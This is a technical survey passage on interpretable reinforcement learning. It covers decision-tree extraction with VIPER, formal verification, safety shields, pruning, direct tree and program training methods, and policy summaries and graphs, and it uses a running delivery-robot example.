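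Bastani and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the return lost by a weighted form of DAGGER. The limit weights each error by how much return it could lose, so mistakes count for little in states where the choice of action matters little. But the proof requires a learner whose training loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also the global minimum, and trees don't meet this condition. VIPER uses the procedure to train trees, so the guarantee doesn't cover it and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

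### Teachers without Q-values

The weights require a teacher that supplies Q-values. Some networks output only action probabilities, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as the Q-value. This is based on a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, in which probabilities and Q-values are directly related. For a network trained in another way, the weight may reflect only how much more probability the network gives one action than the others, and this difference can be large even when the choice of action has little effect on the reward.

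Continuous actions are another difficulty, because computing the weight requires the lowest Q-value over all possible actions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists VIPER as suitable only for discrete actions, although Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for two tasks with continuous actions. Kohler and colleagues used the weighted method only with teachers trained by a form of Q-learning. Developers with other teachers can still use DAGGER without weights.

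### Results on Pong, cart-pole and a running robot

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four main tasks. In toy Pong, a simplified version of the Atari game, a wall replaces the opponent. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole on it.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
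| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees achieved the highest possible return, and the fourth lost about 4%. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) later reported much larger losses on some simulated robots.

In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while DAGGER without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. The researchers attribute the difference to VIPER's accuracy in the states that matter most, such as those where a wrong move loses the point.

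The teacher also helped. When Bastani and colleagues used an existing method to train trees on cart-pole without a teacher, the return was only 104 after 200,000 trial runs. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the approach to tasks with several agents.

### Why a tree is easier to check than a network

VIPER's main purpose was verification, which means proving that a policy has a certain property in every state of interest. Testing checks only the states that occur during the tests.

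Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of states, and the agent takes the same action throughout that region. To prove that the robot never enters an occupied aisle, a program can check whether any leaf with the action "short aisle" covers a state with a person. The robot's tree has only one "short aisle" leaf, and it covers no states with a person.

A network's boundaries between actions can run in any direction and depend on many neurons at once. Kohler and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the computation needed to verify a network can grow exponentially with its number of parameters. In their own tests, verification times also rose steeply with network size.

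Bastani and colleagues checked three properties: robustness, correctness and stability.

Robustness means that small changes in the input don't change the action. For a given state, the program measures the distance to the nearest leaf region with a different action. Suppose the robot's tree takes the long aisle when an obstacle is less than 3 metres away. At a measured distance of 2.2 metres, a sensor error of less than 0.8 metres can't change the choice. For the 769-node Pong tree, each such calculation took under 3 seconds. For a network, the verification program Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour.

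Kohler and colleagues object that the programs for checking trees and networks are so different that the times are hard to compare. The network in this test also wasn't the tree's teacher, which worked from images. The times show that checking this tree was practical, but they don't reliably measure how much easier trees are to check in general.

In toy Pong, the tree was correct if the paddle never missed the ball. The researchers could prove this for a game of any length by showing that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. A program searched for a starting position where this fails and found one near the edge. From there, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball, even though the tree had a perfect average return over 50 test games.

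They found they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation or by lengthening the paddle slightly. With either change, the program proved that the tree never loses. The network didn't make this mistake, so copying had introduced it, but the researchers could not tell whether the network made others.

For cart-pole, the program took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics.

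Stability is a stricter property, which requires the pole to settle upright. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite perfect returns, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers therefore extracted a new tree from a different teacher, an engineering controller with its own stability guarantee. Again using an approximation of the physics, they proved that this tree brings the pole to rest from a small range of positions close to upright, though the choice of teacher contributed as much to this result as the tree did.

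### What happens after ten steps

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained new cart-pole trees with VIPER and followed them for much longer. Its program starts with a box containing all permitted starting states. The tree's tests split the box into pieces with one action each, and the program uses the equations of motion to move each piece forward one step. It then checks whether any piece includes a fallen pole or a cart outside the permitted area, and repeats the process.

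It has to round each piece up to a slightly larger box, so a result of "safe" is a proof, but a reported failure may be a false alarm caused by the extra space.

König and colleagues chose three VIPER trees with average returns of at least 490 out of 500. All three passed the ten-step check, but the researchers could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found real failures within that time for two. One of those two trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

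They also used the failures to repair trees that had been trained directly by reinforcement learning. Their procedure starts half of the new training episodes several steps before a failure. In cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the return fell from 496 to 423. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every permitted start, and the return rose.

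Such proofs need exact equations for the environment, cover only a fixed number of steps and use a lot of memory. No exact equations describe a warehouse with people walking around, so a proof about the robot would depend on assumptions about how people move.

### Trees that explain a safety shield

Trees can also explain just the safety rules around a network, while the network still chooses the actions. A shield is a program that enforces such rules by blocking actions whose risk exceeds a limit. It is usually a large table of states and permitted actions, which is as hard to read as a network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains such a table at three levels of detail.

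Suppose the robot's shield blocks any action with a collision risk above 10%. At the occupied aisle, the explanations would be:

1. A first tree classifies the state as critical, because a person is in the short aisle. "Critical" means that some actions are too risky and others are not.
2. A second tree shows that the shield permits only the long aisle here.
3. A diagram of possible events shows how entering the short aisle leads to a collision in 30% of cases.

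In the largest test, a motorway with three lanes and variable speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the first-level tree had 57 and the second-level trees averaged about 45. The trees are small partly because people can supply useful features, such as the distance to the next car. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations with users.

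These trees describe the shield exactly, so their fidelity to the network isn't an issue. But they can't explain why the network chooses one permitted action over another. For example, when the short aisle is clear, the shield permits both aisles, and the trees don't show why the robot takes the short one.

The network keeps its skill, but the shield can still lower the return. If the short aisle's risk were 15%, its expected return would be 3, compared with 2 for the long aisle, and the shield would block the choice with the higher return. A designer may well want that, since a shield is meant to put safety before reward.

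### When a tree is not readable

A decision tree is readable only if people understand the features in its tests. If the robot's input were a camera image, a test might check whether pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.3, which would mean nothing to the owner. VIPER's Pong tree used seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, although the network it copied used images. Kohler and colleagues also used versions of Atari games that list the objects on the screen. A real robot would need a separate program to detect people, and that program is often another network. A proof about the tree then holds only if the program detects people correctly.

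Ordinary trees also test one feature at a time, which Milani and colleagues list as a drawback. Suppose the robot should take the short aisle only if the person will leave before it arrives. The tree can compare each of the two times with a fixed cutoff but not with each other, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary between the two actions with a staircase. If both times are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, a staircase of five equal steps gets 5% of cases wrong. Using ten steps halves the error to 2.5% but doubles the number of leaves.

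A designer who notices the problem can add the difference between the two times as a feature, so that one test is enough. Oblique trees solve it automatically by testing weighted sums of features, but a weighted sum of a battery level, a distance and a speed is harder to interpret than a single measurement.

Size is the most obvious limit. The 769-node Pong tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves. A person can trace the few tests that led to one action, so the tree can provide a local explanation, but it is too large to keep in mind as a global one. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* similarly says that the rule behind an action is always available, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Kohler and colleagues add that a very deep tree can be harder to read as a whole than a compact network.

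Some of the tree's size is unnecessary. If both leaves below a test have the same action, a program can delete the test without changing the policy. Ringer and Tokic also remove branches that the agent rarely uses, checking the return after each pruning step. This check matters because a rarely used branch may handle an emergency.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

A developer can use the tree to explain the network or to replace it. The same tree has different strengths in each role.

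| | Tree beside the network | Tree in place of the network |
|---|---|---|
| What chooses the actions | The network | The tree |
| Agent's return | Unchanged | May rise or fall |
| If the two disagree | The explanation is wrong | The agent follows the tree |
| A proof about the tree | Doesn't cover the agent | Covers the agent, under the proof's assumptions |

In the first role, the tree is useful only if it closely matches the network's policy. Milani and colleagues point out that people read the approximate model, not the original policy. They also warn that a copy may be unreliable in situations missing from its training data, which are often the ones people want explained.

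An average fidelity score can hide such failures. If a person were in the short aisle on only 1% of trips, a tree that always took that aisle would agree with the network 99% of the time but be wrong every time the person was there. Its return would be only 0.02 lower than the network's, so the owner would not notice the problem from either number. A useful check therefore measures fidelity separately for rare and dangerous states.

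A tree can match the network on every recorded trip and still use different information. Suppose again that a low battery always coincides with an occupied aisle. Testing the battery then separates the network's choices just as well as testing for a person, and CART may pick either test. A tree that tests the battery would be a false explanation of the network, whose choices depend on whether a person is there. If that tree replaced the network, its diagram would accurately describe the robot's policy, but the policy would be dangerous because the robot would drive into an occupied aisle after a recharge.

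This fault is easy to find because anyone reading the tree can see that it never checks for people. The owner can then correct the test by hand, as Bastani and colleagues did for toy Pong. Finding the same fault in a network would take experiments with changed inputs.

A deployed tree shows the rule but not the reason for it. The robot's tree contains no Q-values, so an owner who wants to see the trade-off between time and safety still needs a post-hoc reward decomposition.

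## How much reward is lost when a policy is made readable?

To measure how much reward a readable policy loses, researchers run the tree and the network on the same task and compare their returns. Ringer and Tokic did this for ten tasks, with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The table gives seven of the results, each with its spread.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
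| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Swimmer (a swimming robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The tree loses 44% of the network's return on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. It also walks much less reliably on Walker2d, where the spread of its returns is more than half their average. On the other tasks, including the three left out here, the tree's return is close to the network's or higher.

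A percentage loss depends on how good the network was. The half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues lost only about 4%, with nearly five times as many leaves. Yet its return was 4,014, lower than the 5,023 here, because the network it copied was much weaker. (The two versions of the simulator may differ.)

The tree's win on LunarLander has a similar explanation. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had adapted too closely to its training and that the simpler tree generalised better. The result shows that a tree can improve on a weak network, but a return of 149 is below 200, the score at which the task is usually considered solved, and other researchers have trained networks that score well above 200.

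### What pruning does to size and return

The tree-fitting program tends to use all the leaves it is allowed, even on CartPole, which needs very few. Ringer and Tokic tried three ways of pruning the trees, including removing everything below a certain depth and turning a branch into a leaf once nearly all its examples have the same action.

Their own method, DACP, removes the nodes the agent visits least, in batches. If the return then falls by more than a set amount, or below an overall minimum, it restores the batch and tries again with half of it. DACP did best on most tasks, and on CartPole it cut the tree to six leaves without reducing the return. The table shows some of its steps on LunarLander with continuous actions.

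| Leaves | Return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves keeps 87% of the largest tree's return with 3% of its leaves, and has a higher return than the tree with 126. However, the returns vary widely, and the best of many noisy measurements is likely to be high partly by chance, so an owner should test the chosen tree again on new episodes. On most tasks, the return fell slowly as the trees got smaller, then dropped sharply below a certain size.

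Like VIPER's 769-node Pong tree, a tree with 1,024 leaves can explain single actions but is too long to read as a whole. Printed with one test or leaf per line and 50 lines per page, it would fill about 40 pages. The tree with 32 leaves would fill just over one page.

Ringer and Tokic doubt that counting a tree's leaves is enough to measure how readable it is. A larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure features. They did not test their trees on readers.

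### Measuring readability without readers

Kohler and colleagues propose two other measures that don't require a user study. They use the time a computer takes to choose one action to estimate the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it.

Software libraries hide much of the arithmetic, so the researchers first rewrote each policy as a plain Python program containing every comparison, multiplication and addition explicitly. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements regardless of size.

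Kohler and colleagues compared linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small networks. Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by running time, because the program follows only one path through a tree. This agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than formulas. A small network could be more readable than a tree when readability was measured by size, in line with the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton's point, cited in the paper, that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree.

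This support is limited because Kohler and colleagues did not test any readers, and the user studies they cite were about classifiers. The measures also miss things that matter to people. If a programmer renamed the robot's feature "person in the short aisle" to "x17", the tree would run just as fast and take up less space, but the owner could no longer understand it. Multiplying two decimals also takes a person far longer than comparing them, while a computer does both in almost the same time. The measures are more useful for comparing two versions of the same kind of policy than for showing that anyone can read either.

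No type of policy gave the best balance of return and readability on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong, where the more complex policies failed to solve the game. The number of features in the state was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180.

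A policy can count as solving a task, however, and still lose much of the reward. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at a return of 3,000, about a third of the return of Ringer and Tokic's network. Their threshold for Walker2d is 2,000, while Ringer and Tokic's is 1,500, so a tree with a return of 1,815 solves the task only by Ringer and Tokic's standard.

### Letting the agent choose the tests

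A copied tree is trained to match the network's policy even when the tree is too small to reproduce it. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with PotholeWorld, a three-lane road 50 units long. Lane 1 gives 10% less reward per unit than lanes 2 and 3, but those lanes have potholes that each subtract 5 points.

The best driver switches between lanes 2 and 3 to avoid the potholes, but a decision tree needs many tests to store the potholes' positions. A shallow tree trained to copy this driver switches at the wrong places and hits some potholes. A shallow tree would earn more reward by staying in lane 1 wherever its tests can't locate the potholes.

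Topin and colleagues' method, CUSTARD, can find such a tree because the agent chooses the tests during training. It extends the decision problem in four ways:

1. At the start of each decision, the agent knows only the lowest and highest possible value of each feature.
2. It can either act or test whether a feature is above a certain value.
3. A test narrows the known range of that feature and costs a small penalty, but nothing else in the environment changes.
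4. After an action, the ranges return to their full width.

The policy's only input is these ranges, so its tests and actions always form a decision tree. A program extracts the tree by following both results of every test. The developer can therefore train a neural network and still get a tree that matches the learned policy exactly.

Suppose the delivery robot has to choose an aisle in this way. Without a test, the robot does best by always taking the short aisle, which gives an average return of 3. Testing for a person raises the average to 4 minus the penalty, so the test is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 1. Testing the battery level would never be worthwhile.

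In PotholeWorld, the best version of CUSTARD averaged a return of 49.2 out of a possible 50, while VIPER averaged 46.3. Always driving in lane 1 would earn about 45. When Topin and colleagues limited the depth of the trees, CUSTARD consistently had the higher return. In a production-planning task, both methods achieved the best possible return, but CUSTARD's trees were about four levels deep and VIPER's about six. On CartPole, both reached the maximum return with trees two levels deep.

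These tasks are small, and the researchers designed PotholeWorld so that pruning the best large tree would not give the best small one. It is also unclear how well CUSTARD works on larger problems. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an exact version, which stores its policy in a table, consistently found the best tree for simple classification tasks. When a neural network replaced the table, as larger problems require, training soon settled on worse trees.

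### Soft trees made hard

Gradient training doesn't work directly on an ordinary tree, because a tiny change to a cutoff usually changes nothing and occasionally changes the action completely. A soft tree avoids this by following both branches at once, for example 70% left and 30% right, and blending the results. Its tests usually combine several features, and after training the developer replaces each test with a yes-or-no test of a single feature.

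This last step can greatly reduce a policy's return. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports that it reduced a soft tree's return from 500 to 128 on CartPole, and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum, where the best possible return is 0.

SYMPOL, the method developed by Marton and colleagues, uses yes-or-no tests throughout. It treats each test as soft only when it computes the gradient, so the tree it trains is also the tree that the owner uses. They compared SYMPOL with trees copied by a simplified form of VIPER, which they found to perform about as well as the full version for small trees.

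| Policy | Average nodes | CartPole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 500 | −191 |
| SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −323 |
| Copied tree, up to 8 levels | 291.6 | 476 | −854 |
| Hardened soft tree | 16.5 | 128 | −1,343 |

SYMPOL avoids the loss from hardening, but its trees can still do worse than a network. On LunarLander, SYMPOL's return was −57, compared with 241 for the network.

### Short programs

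Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, train programs made of if-else statements. Their program for CartPole has a single statement. It pushes the cart left if

−0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0,

and otherwise right. Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and rate of turning. This program earns the maximum return of 500. It is very short, but a reader has to interpret four weights at once.

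Training begins with a mixture of programs of different lengths, each with a probability. An earlier method, π-PRL, keeps the mixture for the first half of training, then discards all but the most probable program and trains that one further. In a maze with a four-legged robot, this reduced the return from 363 to −506 because the discarded programs had contributed to the robot's skill. Further training raised the return only to −224.

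DiPRL narrows the mixture gradually by adding a penalty for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p_d log p_d,

where p_d is the probability of the program with d levels. H is 0 when one program has all the probability. Hu and colleagues show that selecting the most probable program discards at most a share 1 − e^(−H) of the total, which is less than 1% when H is 0.01. In the maze, DiPRL's final program had a return of 220.

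The table compares DiPRL with VIPER and with the network that VIPER copied. Programs and trees could have up to six levels.

| Task | Network | VIPER | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −63 | −68 | −80 |
| MountainCar | −99 | −97 | −111 |
| DoorKey (opening a door in a grid) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 260 |
| HalfCheetah with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |

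VIPER does better on Acrobot and MountainCar, and DiPRL does better on the last three tasks. The hurdles result is weak evidence about copying, because the network VIPER copied had itself failed. DiPRL's conditions can also combine several features, while VIPER's trees test one at a time. The averages come from only three training runs. Hu and colleagues leave for future work whether people find the programs easier to understand.

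### Searching for the best small tree

If the developer has a complete model of a task with finitely many states, a program can search for the best decision tree of a given depth. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with four levels. The best tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps, because it ignores a complicated corner that the robot seldom needs to enter.

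The program dtPaynt considers trees in large groups. For each group, it calculates an upper limit on the return any tree in the group can achieve. If this limit is no higher than the return of the best tree found so far, the program discards the group. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent the policy that achieves the limit. If none can, the program splits the group and repeats the process.

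Andriushchenko and colleagues compared dtPaynt with dtControl, which copies a fixed policy into a tree. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best policy scores 1, dtPaynt's tree for one communication protocol scored 0.93 and was about 38 times smaller than dtControl's. For a model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. In a harder maze, it found a tree that was 25 times smaller but scored only 0.76.

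dtPaynt often reached its 20-minute limit before it had considered every tree. OMDT, an earlier exact method, was even slower. *SPOT* (2025) reports that OMDT needed hours to overtake VIPER on tic-tac-toe. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) also accepts a small loss of performance in order to shrink trees, and its trees are often at most half the size of those from dtNESt, a competing program.

### Named features, images and many joints

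Trees do best on tasks with a few named features. In one of Marton and colleagues' grid tasks, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL's tree scored 0.95 and the network scored 0.76.

In another grid task, SYMPOL and the network both reached the goal reliably, but SYMPOL's tree showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did the networks. They retrained SYMPOL with random positions, and the new tree solved the altered tasks. The readable policy lost almost no reward on the original task, and reading it revealed a fault that was not visible in the return.

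Bodies with many joints are harder to control with a decision tree. HalfCheetah's state has 17 features, and splitting each one once would take 2¹⁷ = 131,072 leaves, so a tree with 1,024 leaves cannot distinguish most combinations. If each leaf holds a fixed set of motor commands, the tree can also produce at most 1,024 different sets, whereas a network can adjust its commands continuously.

Images have no named features to test, so Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, keep most of the network and replace only its last step. The new step compares the network's encoding of the current state with one recorded example for each type of action. In a car-racing game, the modified network's return was 220.9, against 219.6 for the original. For a simulated humanoid with 17 motor controls, it was 75,113, against 74,931.

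These policies lose no measurable reward, but only a small part of them is readable. Such a method could show that the delivery robot took the long aisle because the scene resembled a certain recorded one, but not whether the person or the yellow vest made the two scenes similar.

### Where a loss comes from

Results on CartPole, Swimmer and several grid tasks show that a readable policy doesn't have to perform worse than a network. When it does, the cause may be the limit on its size, errors in copying or training, or the kind of test a decision tree can use. Published comparisons often don't separate these causes. The table shows four studies of LunarLander.

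| Study | Network | Copied tree | Tree or program trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringer and Tokic | 149 | 233 (up to 1,024 leaves) | – |
| Marton and colleagues | 241 | −150 (up to 8 levels) | −57 |
| Hu and colleagues | 283 | 164 (up to 6 levels) | 260 |
| Vamshi and Yang | 215 | −423 | – |

The copied tree with up to six levels did far better than the one with up to eight, so size alone can't explain these differences. The networks, the training data and the details of the copying must account for much of the gap. A single poor score for VIPER is therefore weak evidence that trees can't do a task.

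Some experiments isolate one cause of the lost reward. In the slippery maze, the extra half step comes entirely from the size limit, because the program found the best possible two-level tree. In PotholeWorld, CUSTARD found better trees than VIPER under the same depth limit, so part of VIPER's loss came from copying a policy that didn't fit in a tree of that depth.

Unsuitable features can also make a tree large. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a fruit-picking game for which the standard method produced a tree with 15 levels. The available tests were unsuitable, and the tree had to reproduce the policy's arbitrary choices between equally good actions. Fixing only one of these problems did not produce a small tree. When the researchers added tests for which type of fruit was most plentiful and also let the program search for a different policy, it found a small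 tree within a minute. That tree's rule was to pick whichever type had the most fruit left.

An owner whose tree performs badly can look for the cause in the same way. If allowing more leaves restores the return, the tree was too small. If it doesn't, the owner can collect more of the network's choices in the states the tree reaches, as DAGGER does. If that doesn't help either, the tree probably needs better features or tests that combine several features.

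## Which moments show a person how the agent behaves?

When no readable decision tree performs well enough, people can still learn about an agent by watching it. That takes time, and much of what they see is uninformative, like a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour. A policy summary replaces a long recording with a few chosen scenes, a diagram or a short text.

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, propose that a summary of an agent's behaviour should cover the situations that interest the user, be short enough to take in, suit the user's purpose and indicate how likely each situation is. It is meant to describe in advance what the agent will do, whereas most explanations of single decisions come afterwards. A short summary can't show everything, so the main difficulty is choosing what to include.

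### HIGHLIGHTS: scenes where the choice matters most

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose scenes by how much the agent could lose through a wrong action. Their score for a state is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a.

A turn in a city scores low if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time. A motorway exit scores high if missing it causes a long delay. The algorithm works as follows:

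1. Run the agent in a simulator and calculate the score of each state it reaches.
2. Add scenes to the summary until it is full. After that, a new scene replaces the lowest-scoring one if its own score is higher.
3. Save each scene as a clip that includes the steps before and after the important state.
4. After choosing a scene, wait a set number of steps before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

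In their tests on the game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, the HIGHLIGHTS score of a state equals the weight VIPER gives it. HIGHLIGHTS uses this number to select scenes to show a person, while VIPER uses it to select training examples for a decision tree.

The delivery robot's scenes score 4 when the short aisle is clear and 2 when it is occupied, so a summary with one scene shows the robot taking the clear short aisle and leaves out the detour. Adding more scenes doesn't help, because scenes with a clear aisle gradually replace all the scenes with an occupied one.

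The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant reduces this repetition. It compares each new scene with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new scene scores higher. An occupied-aisle scene is then compared with other occupied-aisle scenes and keeps its place. But the order of events still matters. If a two-scene summary starts with two clear-aisle trips, which happens a quarter of the time, an occupied-aisle scene can't be added, because its score of 2 is lower than the 4 of either scene already there.

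Amir and Amir tested the summaries by showing people clips of Pac-Man agents of different skill and asking them to pick one to play on their behalf. Some summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, while others used random clips or the first clips of a run. People picked the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS and rated its summaries as more helpful. The more varied summaries improved their choices further. The task suits HIGHLIGHTS because much of a Pac-Man agent's skill shows when ghosts are close, but it doesn't test whether people can predict what the agent does the rest of the time.

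Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the number of possible actions. As with VIPER's weight, adding one disastrous option, such as driving into a wall, would make the robot's two scenes look almost equally important. The score also relies on the agent's own estimates. If the robot wrongly puts the collision risk in the occupied aisle at 20%, it values both aisles at 2 and the scene scores 0. The summary then omits the scene, so the owner doesn't see a mistake they need to know about.

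Other methods select states where the agent strongly prefers one action. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) contrasts HIGHLIGHTS with methods that measure the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy can't distinguish between the delivery robot's states, because the robot always chooses one action with certainty, so its entropy is 0 in every state.

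### Examples from which a viewer can work out the rest

A summary can also aim to let the viewer predict what the agent does in situations that it leaves out. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treat this as a teaching problem. They choose a fixed number of examples so that a program standing in for the viewer can reconstruct as much of the policy as possible. The best examples depend on how the viewer reasons, and they consider two possibilities:

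- With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the viewer infers which rewards the agent is pursuing, then works out what an agent with those rewards would do.
- With imitation, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar situations.

Suppose a viewer who reasons by IRL knows the risks but not the penalties, which are t for a step and c for a collision. If the robot takes the long aisle when the short one is occupied, then 8t must be no more than 4t + 0.3c, so the penalty for a collision is at least 13⅓ times the penalty for a step. The clear-aisle scene shows only that steps are penalized, which the viewer probably assumed already. The occupied-aisle scene, which HIGHLIGHTS leaves out, is therefore enough for this viewer to predict both choices, while a viewer who imitates needs both scenes.

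Lage and colleagues first tested summaries of an agent's behavior with programs as viewers, using a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulation of HIV treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reconstructed the agent's policy more accurately in the grid world, and imitation learning did in the other two. Summaries designed for one method usually worked much worse with the other.

They then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in the grid world or the HIV simulation. People appeared to reason differently in different contexts, and matching the summary to their reasoning helped in some cases. A designer using this method therefore has to find out or guess how the intended viewers reason.

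### Graded lessons and deliberate mistakes

Some researchers borrow methods from classrooms. One method is to make the demonstrations gradually harder, so the viewer learns one trade-off at a time. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, reports that Lee and colleagues found this improved people's predictions of what the agent would do. Narayan adds deliberate mistakes to the demonstrations. For example, the delivery robot might enter the occupied aisle, and the viewer would then have to explain the error and draw the right route.

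Narayan taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots. One group practised by predicting routes, a second also explained its predictions, and a third corrected mistakes that had been common in an earlier study. Everyone then took a test, and 30 people returned for a second test about a day later.

The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the prediction-only group got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. Narayan suggests that explaining and correcting help people remember a policy, but the study had too few participants to confirm this.

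The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, as in IRL, and only 2 mainly copied earlier examples. The IRL group also did better on the tests than most of the others. These results support using IRL to choose examples, at least for tasks like these, where a few visible features determine the costs.

### Graphs that group similar states

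Clips show separate moments, while a policy graph shows how situations lead to one another. Each node is a group of similar states, and each arrow shows an action and how often it leads to another group. Topin and Veloso introduced a graph of this kind in 2019. They estimate the probability of moving from group i to group j from recordings:

P(i, j) = (steps from group i to group j) / (all steps that start in group i).

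A graph for the delivery robot could start at the loading point, with two arrows, each marked 50%, leading to "junction, short aisle occupied" and "junction, short aisle clear". An arrow from the first leads through the long aisle to the delivery point, and an arrow from the second leads there through the short aisle. Unlike the one-scene summary, this graph shows both choices and how often the robot makes each.

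The value of the graph depends on the grouping. If a program put both junction situations into one group, the graph would show the robot taking each aisle half the time, as if it chose at random. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, address this with a method called CAPS. It chooses the grouping that minimises the sum of three terms:

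- the error in the state values that the graph implies
- the average entropy of the actions within each group
- a penalty for each additional group.

Merging the robot's two junction situations would leave one fewer node but give the highest possible entropy for two actions. CAPS also labels each group with simple descriptions that people supply beforehand, such as "moving left slowly".

Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed. They showed 163 online workers a frame from the game and asked which node the frame matched and what the agent would do next. Workers learned the correct node before answering the second question.

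| Graph | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, which doesn't match these results. The 3% without a graph is far below what guessing among three actions would give, probably because the right action is often not the obvious one. CAPS was clearly the easiest graph to use, but the other two had no verbal labels, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the better grouping rather than the labels.

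In a second study, students could ask "what if?" questions about the MountainCar agent. Afterwards, 21 of 44 were more confident that they understood it, and 8 were less confident.

Even a small graph doesn't mark which stages are necessary for success. TLdR and ISA address this by summarising behaviour as subgoals.

### Letting the graph choose the actions

People may find a graph convincing even if it misrepresents the agent. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, test for this by using the graph as a policy. At each step, a program finds the group that matches the current state and takes the agent's most frequent action in that group.

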